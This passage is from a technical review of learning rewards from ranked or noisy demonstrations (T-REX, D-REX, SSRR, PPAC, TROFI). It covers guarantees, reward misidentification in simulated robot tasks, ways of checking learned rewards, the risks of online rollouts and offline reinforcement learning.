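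The error rate alone is a poor guide to how useful a set of labels will be. Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which can interpret images, as raters. In a pole-balancing task, a small model got 46% of the labels wrong, but the policy trained on them scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained with the same share of random errors. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little damage. A larger model got only 7% wrong, but its policy did worse than one trained with 7% random errors (−158 against −22, in a single run).

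*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) learns from sets of runs rather than individual comparisons. Its method, SARA, puts the winners from all the labelled pairs in one set and the losers in another. It trains a network to summarise each set as a list of numbers, keeping summaries of winners close to each other and far from summaries of losers. The reward for a new run is its similarity to the summary of the winners. A few wrong labels put some runs in the wrong set but barely change the overall summary.

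SARA was tested on fixed datasets with human labels, with errors added to 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels. Its returns stayed stable up to 20%, while some competing methods lost as much as 73% of their return on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. Over all 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA's advantage over each competitor was statistically significant. However, SARA rewards similarity to the runs that raters preferred, which may be a poor way to do better than those runs. If raters favour speed, the preferred set will also contain too many fast runs.

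Disagreement between raters is a separate problem, since a single reward function has to average their conflicting views. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward networks and combines them with weights that depend on the run. The combined networks predicted preferences more reliably than single networks on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. They can represent a split between raters who favour speed and raters who favour care, but if all the raters favour speed, the labels contain no information that could correct this bias.

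## When does the learned reward lead to better behaviour than was demonstrated?

Even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee a good policy. For example, T-REX scored zero in Hero although the researchers had ranked its demonstrations by their true scores. In the D-REX study, Brown and colleagues prove that the learned policy must beat the demonstrations' average if a certain condition holds.

### A guarantee that is hard to check

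The proof treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as "the plate is level" or "a tomato is on the raised surface". The features can also be the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. The guarantee holds if

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the gap between the best possible expected return and the demonstrations' average return under the true reward. On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error in any state. The feature-count error, ε_Φ, measures how differently the learned policy and the best policy behave. It is the largest difference between the two policies' totals for any one feature, with later steps discounted.

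Suppose γ is 0.99 and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01. The second term is then 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. The factor of 2 is there because the learned reward could underrate the best policy by 0.01 at every step and overrate the learned policy by the same amount. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up these errors over all future steps, which discounting makes equivalent to 100 undiscounted steps.

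If the highest possible reward per step is 1, the highest possible return is 100. A demonstrator who averages 95 has a shortfall of 5, so the guarantee holds if the feature-count error is below 3. With a reward error of 0.1, the second term rises to 20, and the guarantee can cover only demonstrators who average less than 80.

Nobody can calculate ‖ε‖∞ in practice, because it requires the true reward in every state, including states that no demonstration visited. The ten tomato recordings don't show how the learned reward scores a plate pressed against the wall. Such states matter because reinforcement learning searches for high predicted rewards. If the learned reward is far too high in a single state where the robot can remain, the policy may learn to go there and stay. The other two terms are also unknown because they depend on the best possible policy.

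The policy can still do better than the demonstrations when the condition isn't met. If the learned reward is too high by 5 in every state, the second term is 1,000, but a constant error doesn't change which policy is best in the endless task that the theorem describes. The feature-count error can also be large when two policies behave differently but are equally good. The condition doesn't need this term if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, because no other policy can then have a higher predicted return.

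### How much a ranking narrows down the reward

Brown and colleagues also compare what a learner can infer from a ranking with what it can infer from an expert's behaviour alone. Their example has three actions, which could be delivering the tomato plate, putting it back on the table, and tipping it over. If the true rewards are 1, 0 and −100, an inverse reinforcement learning method given only demonstrations of an expert delivering the plate could infer rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

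That reward identifies the best action, but it gives the same low score to putting the plate down and tipping it over. This matters only when something blocks the way to the raised surface, because the robot then has no reason to avoid tipping the plate. With a ranking of all three outcomes, the learned reward must be lower for tipping the plate than for putting it down, although the ranking doesn't show how much worse tipping is.

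Each comparison in a ranking rules out some combinations of feature weights. In the earlier example, attempt 7 had 25 more level steps than attempt 3 and 25 fewer tilted ones. Ranking attempt 7 higher therefore requires

25 × w(level) − 25 × w(tilted) > 0

so the weight for "level" has to be larger than the weight for "tilted". On a graph with one weight on each axis, this condition draws a straight line through the origin and removes everything on one side. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and what remains is called a *half-space*. Further comparisons make further cuts.

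Brown and colleagues calculate that removing x% of the wrong rewards takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random cuts. For 99%, this gives log₂(100) ≈ 6.6, so about seven cuts are enough. Ten remove 99.9%.

The formula assumes that every cut removes half of the remaining wrong rewards. This is reasonable for the first cut, but later cuts may miss most of the remaining region. With two features, k cuts in random directions leave an average of 1/(k + 1) of the possible weightings, so seven cuts would leave an eighth, and removing 99% would take 99 cuts. With dozens of features, halving is a much better approximation, at least for the first few cuts.

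Real rankings are also far from random. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that random cuts are infeasible in practice and use noisy runs instead. A ranking of ten attempts contains 45 pairs, but only the nine comparisons between neighbours make separate cuts. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so comparing A with C removes nothing new.

Even those nine cuts may be very similar. In the better tomato attempts, the plate is probably more level, the arms move more gently and more tomatoes survive, so a reward for gentle movement alone could match every comparison. D-REX can generate thousands of pairs, but the runs in each pair differ mainly in how random the robot's movements are, so extra pairs may do little to distinguish gentle movement from successful delivery.

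The paper also proves that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity about the reward than knowing the best policy, because the ranking includes every comparison with the best policy. The result doesn't apply to a ranking of ten poor attempts, since they don't include the best policy.

### Right order, wrong reason

A learned reward can rank every demonstration correctly by using a feature that merely accompanies success. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin the player must collect is always on the right. Agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin, and the mistake shows only when the coin is somewhere else.

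Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and made it worse with random actions, as D-REX does with its clone. They used six noise levels from 0 to 1. The largest dataset had 324 runs, which make 52,326 pairs, and the researchers labelled each pair by true return. They trained a reward network with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained a policy on the learned reward. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward.

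| Task | New pairs in the right order | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The low success rates weren't caused by poor reinforcement learning. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, even though the latter succeeded more often. On Reacher, for example, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4.

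The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher speeds on average, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. This bonus hardly affected how the training runs were ordered. But the policy spun the arm far faster than in any of those runs, which made the bonus large enough to outweigh the rest of the learned reward.

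In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is −10 when it is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and +20 behind the head. For runs that stay in front, "a higher position is better" gives the same ranking as "closer to the mouth is better". Past the mouth, the first rule wrongly rewards moving further away, and so did the learned reward.

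Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance on Reacher by removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs. More data raised the success rate for feeding from 6% with 780 pairs to 60% with 52,326, but the rate for itch scratching only rose from 0% to 1%.

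Leaving relevant information out of the reward network's inputs can be just as harmful. In another test of the feeding task, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received all the relevant inputs, but only 4% of the time when it had no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so it was needed only for learning the reward.

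Penalising the policy for visiting states unlike the training data made performance worse. In a preliminary test, the policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds of collecting new runs from the latest policy, labelling them and updating the reward. Noise injection doesn't seem to be the cause of the poor performance, because the rewards learned from noisy runs on Reacher were at least as good as those learned from T-REX-style checkpoints.

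These results show that the problem can be severe even when the labels are correct and the data includes successful runs. They don't show how common it is, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which it occurs. On HalfCheetah, the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger datasets. The true reward for that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input. This may help explain why T-REX and D-REX do so well on it.

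### Pong, Hero and Q\*bert

T-REX's Pong reward has a similar fault. Brown and colleagues found that it favoured long games without a clear winner, possibly because of the scoring rules. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a 21–0 defeat lasts 21 points and a 21–15 defeat lasts 36. All the demonstrations were defeats, and among defeats, the player usually did better in longer games. But a 21–0 victory is as short as a 21–0 defeat, so a reward for length favours close games over easy wins. As expected from such a reward, T-REX's policy lost by an average of two points.

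The failure on Hero is harder to explain. The player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls, destroy enemies and rescue people. The network predicted the lowest reward for a screen where the player sets off a bomb that kills the character instead of breaking the wall, so it had learned something sensible. But the screen with the highest predicted reward was difficult to interpret, and predicted returns matched true returns poorly when play was better than in the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to this poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

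In Q\*bert, T-REX's reward also extrapolated poorly, but its policy far outscored the demonstrations. The policy had found a repeatable way to score by luring Coily, an enemy that chases the player, off the edge of the pyramid, which never happens in the demonstrations. Like D-REX's score from the game's known loophole, this score is poor evidence that the method learned what the demonstrator was trying to do.

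### Checking a learned reward

The simplest check is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how it behaves. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that this is resource-intensive and can lead designers to tune a reward for one particular algorithm. Poor behaviour may also come from a failure of reinforcement learning rather than a bad reward, and Q\*bert shows that a bad reward can look good by this check.

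Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on runs that were better than any demonstration, taken from agents trained for longer on the true reward. T-REX's predictions were accurate for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and weaker for Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left, although this never happened in the demonstrations. The correlation between predicted and true returns was also weaker on the simulated robot Ant, where T-REX did badly.

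This check needs the true reward, so it is only available in experiments. It also uses runs from agents trained on the true reward. Those agents wouldn't spin in Reacher, so a learned reward could pass the check and still give its highest score to spinning.

The same problem affects EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. EPIC ignores differences that can't change the best policy, but its result depends on which states it uses. In one comparison by Tien and colleagues, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on states from the training data (0.210 against 0.233). On states the policy visited during reinforcement learning, the larger network's reward was further away (0.707 against 0.598).

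The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in the 2025 paper, replaces the true reward with human preference labels. It counts the pairs that the reward and the person order the same way (P) and the opposite way (Q). Without ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

so a reward that agrees with a person on 40 of 45 tomato comparisons scores (40 − 5) / 45 = 0.78. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

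*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designers had seen the coefficient and 20% if they hadn't. The group that hadn't seen it had only five people, and the standard error of 20 percentage points implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The researchers also turned the coefficient into a training loss, which matched or outperformed the Bradley–Terry loss on three simulated tasks.

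A high coefficient doesn't rule out the failures that Tien and colleagues found. Their Reacher reward ordered 96.6% of new pairs correctly, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.93, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time.

The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) is a more detailed test from Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. It needs pairs of preferred and rejected runs that begin in the same state, and it has four steps:

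1. Estimate how good each action is for the expert, using the preferred runs.
2. Clone a policy from the rejected runs.
3. Move the clone towards the expert in stages, and save a series of policies that should get steadily better.
4. Run each policy from the recorded starting states, and measure how well the order of its returns under the learned reward matches the expected order.

A score of 1 again means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They compared it with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and with a version of PPAC that uses D-REX-style noise to produce the series of policies.

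| Reward being tested | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | PPAC | PPAC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| True reward plus small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| True reward plus large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same reward everywhere | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.91 |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gave the first three rewards a perfect score, whereas PPAC separated them clearly. In the grid world, the noise version rated the reward with a small irrelevant bonus above the true reward, but on HalfCheetah it put the rewards in the right order.

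PPAC doesn't need the true reward or a policy trained on the learned one, but step 4 needs new runs in the environment. It also assumes that the preferred runs come from an optimal expert. That assumption fails for the ten tomato attempts, where even the best run drops three tomatoes. PPAC would then test whether the reward favours behaviour closer to the best attempts, but not whether it correctly scores behaviour better than those attempts. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score is informative only about situations that the supplied runs cover.

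### Beating the demonstrator without a ranking

Because the learned reward causes so many of these failures, another option is to avoid learning a reward at all. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that people often aim for acceptable results rather than the best possible. Their method trains a policy to beat the demonstrations on each of several measures, such as tomatoes dropped and seconds taken.

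For each cost, the training penalty is

max(0, α × (policy's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1)

where α sets the margin by which the policy has to win. With α = 1, a policy that drops one tomato has no penalty against a demonstration that drops three. A policy that also drops three has a penalty of 1, and one that drops five has a penalty of 3. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat and soon stop affecting training, so the policy learns mainly from the better ones without anyone ranking them.

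If the policy does better than the demonstrations on every cost, the demonstrator should prefer its behaviour however they weigh tomatoes against time. But someone has to choose the costs and know that lower is better for each. This is prior knowledge that T-REX doesn't need. Shah and colleagues also tried learning the costs, but that version needs preference labels.

The researchers tested several versions of the method on five simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations each. The table shows average returns for the main version, which trains in the simulator, and for a version of T-REX given the same costs as inputs.

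| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Focused satisficing | T-REX with the same costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 198 | 199 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 284 | 268 | 195 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 | 90 |

Focused satisficing beat the average demonstration in all five tasks, but it beat the best demonstration only in Cartpole and HalfCheetah. T-REX also did this in those two tasks, but its performance was less consistent overall, and it almost completely failed on Walker.

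When trained on demonstrations from human players of Lunar Lander, focused satisficing scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the players and −310 for T-REX. The other four versions of the method all scored below the players' average.

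## At which steps do these methods need online rollouts?

T-REX, D-REX and SSRR all finish with reinforcement learning in the environment, which takes far more interaction than any earlier step. Before that, T-REX can fit its reward without running a policy, but D-REX has to run a deliberately bad one. SSRR has to learn to imitate the demonstrator online and then run a deliberately bad policy too. The table shows the interaction needed for one task.

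| Step | T-REX | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a starting policy | Not needed | Cloning, no rollouts | AIRL, rollouts throughout |
| Produce ranked runs | None, if someone ranks existing recordings | 100 noisy runs | Noisy runs at 21 levels |
| Fit the reward | None | None | None |
| Train the final policy | 50 million frames (Atari) | 50 million frames (Atari) or 1 million steps (simulated robots) | Reinforcement learning with the new reward |
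| Test the policy | 90 games (Atari) | 60 runs | Further runs |

The table leaves out the original demonstrations. Recording ten tomato attempts also means moving the robot, but the operator is in control throughout.

### Interaction before the final training

D-REX can normally train its clone on a computer, without moving the robot, as long as the demonstrations include actions. BCO has to infer the actions, so it first needs to learn which actions cause which changes on the screen. Brown and colleagues gave it 20,000 steps of random play to learn this. In the D-REX study, they suggest that D-REX could start from a method like BCO, which would let it learn from video. A real robot might then have to move randomly for a while before D-REX added any noise of its own.

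Older inverse reinforcement learning methods need much more interaction because they repeatedly train a policy on a guessed reward, compare the policy with the demonstrator and adjust the reward. If each policy takes a million steps to train and the reward takes 50 adjustments, the total is 50 million steps. A learner that already has an accurate model of the environment can compute the policies without that interaction. T-REX and D-REX train a policy only once, after the reward is finished, because fitting a reward to a ranking doesn't involve a policy.

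SSRR needs online rollouts in its first phase, AIRL, which updates the reward and the policy together instead of fully training a policy for every new reward. This takes less compute, but the policy still has to keep producing new runs to compare with the demonstrations.

S3RR, the variant that replaces noise with weaker training, avoids random actions but needs many more rollouts, because it repeats this phase four or five times, once for each level of quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of levels. On a physical robot, the practice time would grow too.

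For D-REX, Brown and colleagues ran each simulated robot five times at each of 20 noise levels. If every run lasts 1,000 steps, that is 100,000 steps per robot, a tenth of what the final training uses.

### Final training and testing

Fifty million frames take almost ten days of continuous play at an Atari console's normal speed of 60 frames per second. Brown and colleagues trained three policies for each game, which adds up to about a month of play per game.

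PPO needs so many steps partly because it learns only from the current policy's behaviour. For D-REX's simulated robots, it ran the policy for 4,096 steps, used the results to update the policy, and then had to collect new data. A million steps allow about 244 of these rounds. A real robot that acts ten times a second would need about 28 hours of movement to complete them, not counting the time someone spends putting objects back between attempts.

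Testing adds very few rollouts by comparison, but every method needs them, since even a policy trained only on recordings has to run in the environment before anyone knows whether it works there.

### Why the smallest step can be the most dangerous

The number of rollouts is a poor measure of how much harm they might do. In D-REX's noisy runs, about half of all actions were random, and 20 of the 100 runs for each Atari game were entirely random. For the simulated robots, a random action could be any command in the permitted range, including the strongest push in either direction at every joint.

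Suppose a company clones a delivery van policy from a mediocre driver's recordings, then uses D-REX's robot settings on a real road. The clone recovers from its random steering below 30% noise but always hits something at 30% or more. Fourteen of the 20 noise levels are in that range, so 70 of the 100 ranking runs end in a collision. The final training then takes 1,000 runs. If it starts from the clone and the van hits something once in every 50 runs, it causes another 20 collisions. The ranking step therefore causes 3.5 times as many collisions as the final training, in a tenth as many runs.

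The result depends on the policy the final training starts with. Reinforcement learning often starts from a network with random weights, whose first attempts are about as bad as D-REX's noisiest runs. If the van crashed in each of its first 100 training runs and once in every 50 after that, the final training would cause 118 collisions and would be the more dangerous step.

The two steps are also dangerous in different ways. The noisy runs are bad on purpose, so the company can predict roughly when the van will be dangerous and clear the road. In the final training, the danger comes from mistakes in the learned reward that nobody has found yet. If noisy driving is jerky and the learned reward mainly penalises jerkiness, the van may drive smoothly and seem competent until it runs a red light.

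Reducing the noise would make the ranking runs safer but less useful. D-REX learns to score collisions low because they are more common in the noisier runs. If the noise never causes a collision, the ranking contains no direct evidence about collisions, and the reward network can score them only by generalizing from other events. Chen and colleagues point out that noise matters most at critical moments, which makes the problem worse. A random turn of the wheel is most informative at a busy junction, where it is also most dangerous.

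Capping the noise also conflicts with D-REX's rule of discarding pairs of robot runs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3. If the company capped the van's noise at 0.25, no pairs would be left. The company would have to accept pairs with closer noise levels, and probably use longer snippets or more runs to make up for the less reliable labels.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), a study of learning safe behaviour from fixed datasets, objects to any online interaction at this stage. It points out that D-REX and SSRR have to run policies to generate their trajectories, which a learner with only a fixed dataset cannot do. It also describes online interaction as risky in robotics and autonomous driving. The van example suggests particular caution with automatic ranking, because it needs some of the interaction to go badly.

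Brown and colleagues describe D-REX's policies as safer than the demonstrator in most of the Atari games, based on their worst scores. That comparison covers only the finished policies, not the noisy runs or the training used to produce them.

### SSRR on a table-tennis robot

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay tested SSRR on a physical robot arm that learned to return table-tennis balls with topspin, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. In *This Robot Learned Table Tennis*, a Georgia Tech news item about the project, Paleja guides the paddle by hand, and some balls fly off the table.

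The researchers then made the robot's strokes worse by adding noise at nine levels. In simulation, SSRR replaces some actions with uniformly random ones. The researchers couldn't send uniformly random speeds to the real arm, so they used Gaussian disturbances, which are usually small. If the arm's speed can range from −1 to 1, a uniformly random command exceeds 0.3 in magnitude 70% of the time. A Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 is that large only about once in 370 draws.

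This change matters for automatic ranking because the standard way of adding noise was unsuitable even for a stationary arm hitting a light plastic ball. The method can still work with gentler noise, at least on this task, where SSRR's policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL alone. SSRR's policy also returned the ball 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than in the human demonstrations. Some of the advantage over AIRL may come from extra training, since SSRR runs AIRL first and then trains another policy.

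At least part of the learning seems to have taken place on the real arm. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers added jerks to the robot's own motion until it became unstable, and the robot may need a few hours to master a task. The news item doesn't divide those hours between imitation, noisy strokes and final practice. They are still a better guide to what the method requires than the item's opening, in which the robot plays a perfect shot "moments later". The robot has to swing many times, even though a person has to provide only a handful of demonstrations.

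### When rollouts are acceptable

For many tasks, the danger is small or avoidable. All of the main T-REX and D-REX experiments took place in video games or simulators, where a fall or a crash only means taking the time to restart. In such settings, D-REX's need to take random actions is hardly a drawback, and generating rankings this way is much cheaper than paying people to rank runs.

A simulator can also help prevent damage to a physical robot. *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) describes a Google system that uses one partly for this purpose and has kept up rallies of hundreds of shots with a person. Policies trained in the simulator can play on the real robot without further training. The physical system also resets itself automatically, so the robot can practise without someone preparing every attempt.

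The simulator has to be accurate about what happens when behaviour goes wrong, which is often the hardest part to model. If a simulated plate has slightly too much friction, for example, tomatoes will stay on it when they would really roll off, and the noisy runs will make jerky movements look less harmful than they are.

Engineers who lack a good simulator can make the real trials safer by using a weak or padded arm, limiting its speed, replacing the tomatoes with rubber balls, or having someone ready to press a stop button. They could test the delivery van on a closed track with a safety driver. For a tomato robot, these precautions are probably enough, since the worst likely outcome is a mess on the floor.

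Precautions change the data. If the safety driver always brakes in time, D-REX can still label the noisier run as worse, because the label depends only on the noise level. But the runs contain near misses and no collisions, so the reward is learned without any examples of a collision. Near misses may be good enough if they look much like the start of a crash, but they are a poor substitute if the dangerous part comes later, such as when the van slides after a sudden turn.

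### What new rollouts add

Fixed recordings show only what happened after the actions someone took. The learner's actions often lead to situations that no recording covers, and new rollouts show what happens after those actions.

GoalsEye, another Google table-tennis system, had to return balls to chosen spots on the opponent's side of the table. After training on 2,480 demonstrations, it landed the ball within 30 centimetres of the target only 9% of the time, according to Google Research's *Table Tennis* (2022). After the robot practised about 13,500 more shots at random targets, its accuracy rose to 43%, according to Popular Science's *Google is training robots to interact with humans through ping pong*.

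GoalsEye labels each practice shot with the spot where the ball landed, so a shot that misses its target becomes a correct example of how to hit somewhere else. It doesn't use a ranking or a reward. The practice produced more than five times as much data as the demonstrations, so part of the improvement may come from having more examples. The method also relies on misses being harmless. If a van hit a wall during practice, the crash would still give a correctly labeled example, but it would also do damage.

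In ranking methods, new rollouts can also expose mistakes in the reward. Tien and colleagues studied a Reacher reward that ordered 96.6% of new pairs correctly. Its fault became obvious only when a policy trained on it folded up the arm and spun it. Checking the existing runs would not have shown the fault as clearly, because none of them contained such fast spinning.

T-REX and D-REX learn the reward before the final policy training starts and don't update it using the new rollouts. The policy can therefore spend millions of steps exploiting a mistake in the reward. A person watching the policy may notice the mistake, but the algorithm only records a high predicted return. Rollouts can correct the reward only if something other than the learned reward judges them. Christiano and colleagues get those judgements from people during training. This corrects mistakes where they occur, but it reintroduces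 human labelling and still needs online rollouts.

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, 2025) automates the correction. Its reward is an estimate of task progress based on the first observation, the current one and the goal. During online training, the method lowers its estimates for observations unlike those it learned from. If the tomato robot is mistakenly rewarded for pressing its plate against the wall, the correction should lower that reward further the more often the robot does it.

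This kind of correction can conflict with the aim of outperforming the demonstrator. A plate arriving with all eight tomatoes is also unlike anything in the ten recordings, so a rule that penalizes unfamiliar observations may lower its score along with the wall's. Labels from a person would easily separate the two cases, but the preliminary test by Tien and colleagues suggests that even repeated relabelling may not be enough to produce a good policy.

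## Can the reward be learned and used from a fixed dataset?

Offline reinforcement learning trains the policy on a fixed dataset, so it could remove the need for the rollouts that T-REX uses in its final training. The delivery company could rank some of its recorded journeys, fit a reward to the ranking, and train the policy on all of its recordings.

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms tend to fail when trained only on a fixed dataset, because they detect errors in their estimates by trying actions.

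### Actions that nobody recorded

Many of these algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Each recorded step provides a training target for it:

target = r̂ + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state in the recording. The maximum is over every action a′ available in that state, including those that nobody took.

Suppose the tomato robot is halfway to the raised surface and can move its arms in ten ways, each of which would deliver five tomatoes. The estimates for the two movements in the recordings will be close to 5, but the other eight are guesses and might range from 2 to 9. The learner takes the maximum, 9, which raises the target for the previous state, so the error spreads back through the run. An online learner would lower its estimate after trying that movement and delivering only five tomatoes, but an offline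 learner can't try it.

A learned reward adds more guesswork. If a person has ranked only 5% of the recordings, the reward network has to score the other 95%, which it wasn't trained on. The value function then extends those scores to actions that appear in no recording.

### Pessimism

Offline algorithms protect against such errors through *pessimism*, which means valuing actions that are rare in the data below their estimates. Some subtract a penalty that grows as an action becomes rarer. With a penalty of 4/√n, where n is the number of times an action was recorded, an action recorded 100 times with an estimated value of 5 scores 4.6, and an action recorded once with an estimated value of 7 scores 3. Others keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

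Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a reward fitted to comparisons can lead to a poor policy without pessimism, however many comparisons there are. Their proof uses one decision with four options, which could be four ways of carrying the plate:

| Carry | True reward |
|---|---|
| Slow, two-handed | 0.1 |
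| Slow, one-handed | 0 |
| Fast, two-handed | −0.9 |
| Fast, one-handed | −1 |

The true reward adds −1 for carrying the plate fast and 0.1 for using both hands. Raters compare the two fast carries hundreds of times, but they compare a fast one-handed carry with a slow one-handed carry only once. If their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, there is a 27% chance that they prefer the fast carry in that single comparison. If they do, the fitted reward gives speed a positive weight, and the robot carries the plate fast. Further comparisons between the two fast carries can't correct this.

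The pessimistic version considers every reward function reasonably consistent with the comparisons and gives each carry its lowest score under any of those functions. The weight for speed is estimated from only one comparison, so it could plausibly be very negative, and both fast carries get low scores. The weight for using both hands is estimated from hundreds of comparisons, so the slow two-handed carry scores close to its true reward. As the number of comparisons n grows, the expected loss from a bad choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

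The slow two-handed carry appears in none of the comparisons, so pessimism doesn't always prevent a robot from choosing something new. Pessimism works here because the features are known and the data cover the one that matters. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks, and suggest existing offline algorithms as approximations. The example is also deliberately unfavourable to ordinary fitting, since a few more comparisons between fast and slow carries would solve the problem without pessimism.

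*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for comparisons of whole trajectories. The main term in its limit on the policy's shortfall is proportional to

H² √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's states and actions. If trajectories become twice as long, the same limit requires sixteen times as many comparisons. If the data leave out something the best policy has to do, C has no finite value and the guarantee disappears.

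### TROFI

*TROFI*, from researchers at the game company Electronic Arts and in Florence, fits a T-REX reward to a ranked subset of the runs and labels the whole dataset with it. It then trains a policy on the labelled dataset with a simple pessimistic algorithm called TD3+BC, which adjusts the policy π to maximise

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action in the recording. The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second penalises departures from the recorded action. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q.

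If Q averages 100, λ is 0.025. Suppose the recorded command to one joint is 0.2. Changing it to 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.09, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the estimated value by more than 3.6. Changing it to 1.0 adds a penalty of 0.64 and must raise the estimated value by more than 25.6. The policy can therefore improve on the recordings, but large changes require a much larger gain in estimated value than small ones.

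Dividing by the average size of Q also compensates for the undetermined scale of a T-REX reward. Doubling every reward doubles Q and halves λ, so the balance between the two terms stays the same.

The researchers tested the method on twelve datasets from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning, and one from a 3D video game. The D4RL datasets cover three robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" data record everything such an agent did while learning, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert runs. On the D4RL scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table shows averages over the three robots.

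| Training data | TROFI | True reward | ORIL | Cloning | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 70.7 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 26.0 | 36.6 |
| Medium-replay | 61.4 | 62.2 | 64.7 | 20.9 | 11.4 |
| Medium-expert | 101.1 | 99.2 | 83.9 | 56.4 | 30.4 |
| Expert | 105.9 | 105.6 | 48.2 | 90.9 | 21.6 |

TROFI's scores on the thirteen datasets add up to 1,052, compared with 1,026 for TD3+BC with the true reward. ORIL was the best baseline with results for every dataset, but it scored only 837 even though it also received expert recordings. Most of its shortfall came from the expert datasets, and it did slightly better than TROFI on the medium and medium-replay data. Another method, OTR, has no results for the expert datasets.

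TROFI's lead over the true reward depends on how the researchers chose the share of runs to rank. They tried 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% and reported the best result for each dataset. Across the twelve D4RL datasets, these results total 1,017, against 992 for the true reward. With one percentage for all twelve, TROFI's total would be between 960 and 987, slightly below the true reward but well above ORIL's 806. Choosing the best percentage by test score also requires running several finished policies in the environment, which an offline method is meant to avoid.

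Ranking 5% of the runs gave a total of 963, slightly higher than ranking all of them. On one Hopper dataset, 5% is only about ten runs, which a person could easily rank, but the researchers used the runs' recorded returns to order them instead. To imitate human mistakes, they randomly moved 20% of the ranked runs to different positions. The score on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data fell only from 92.5 to 90.0. These errors were random, so the test doesn't show what would happen if every rater preferred fast runs.

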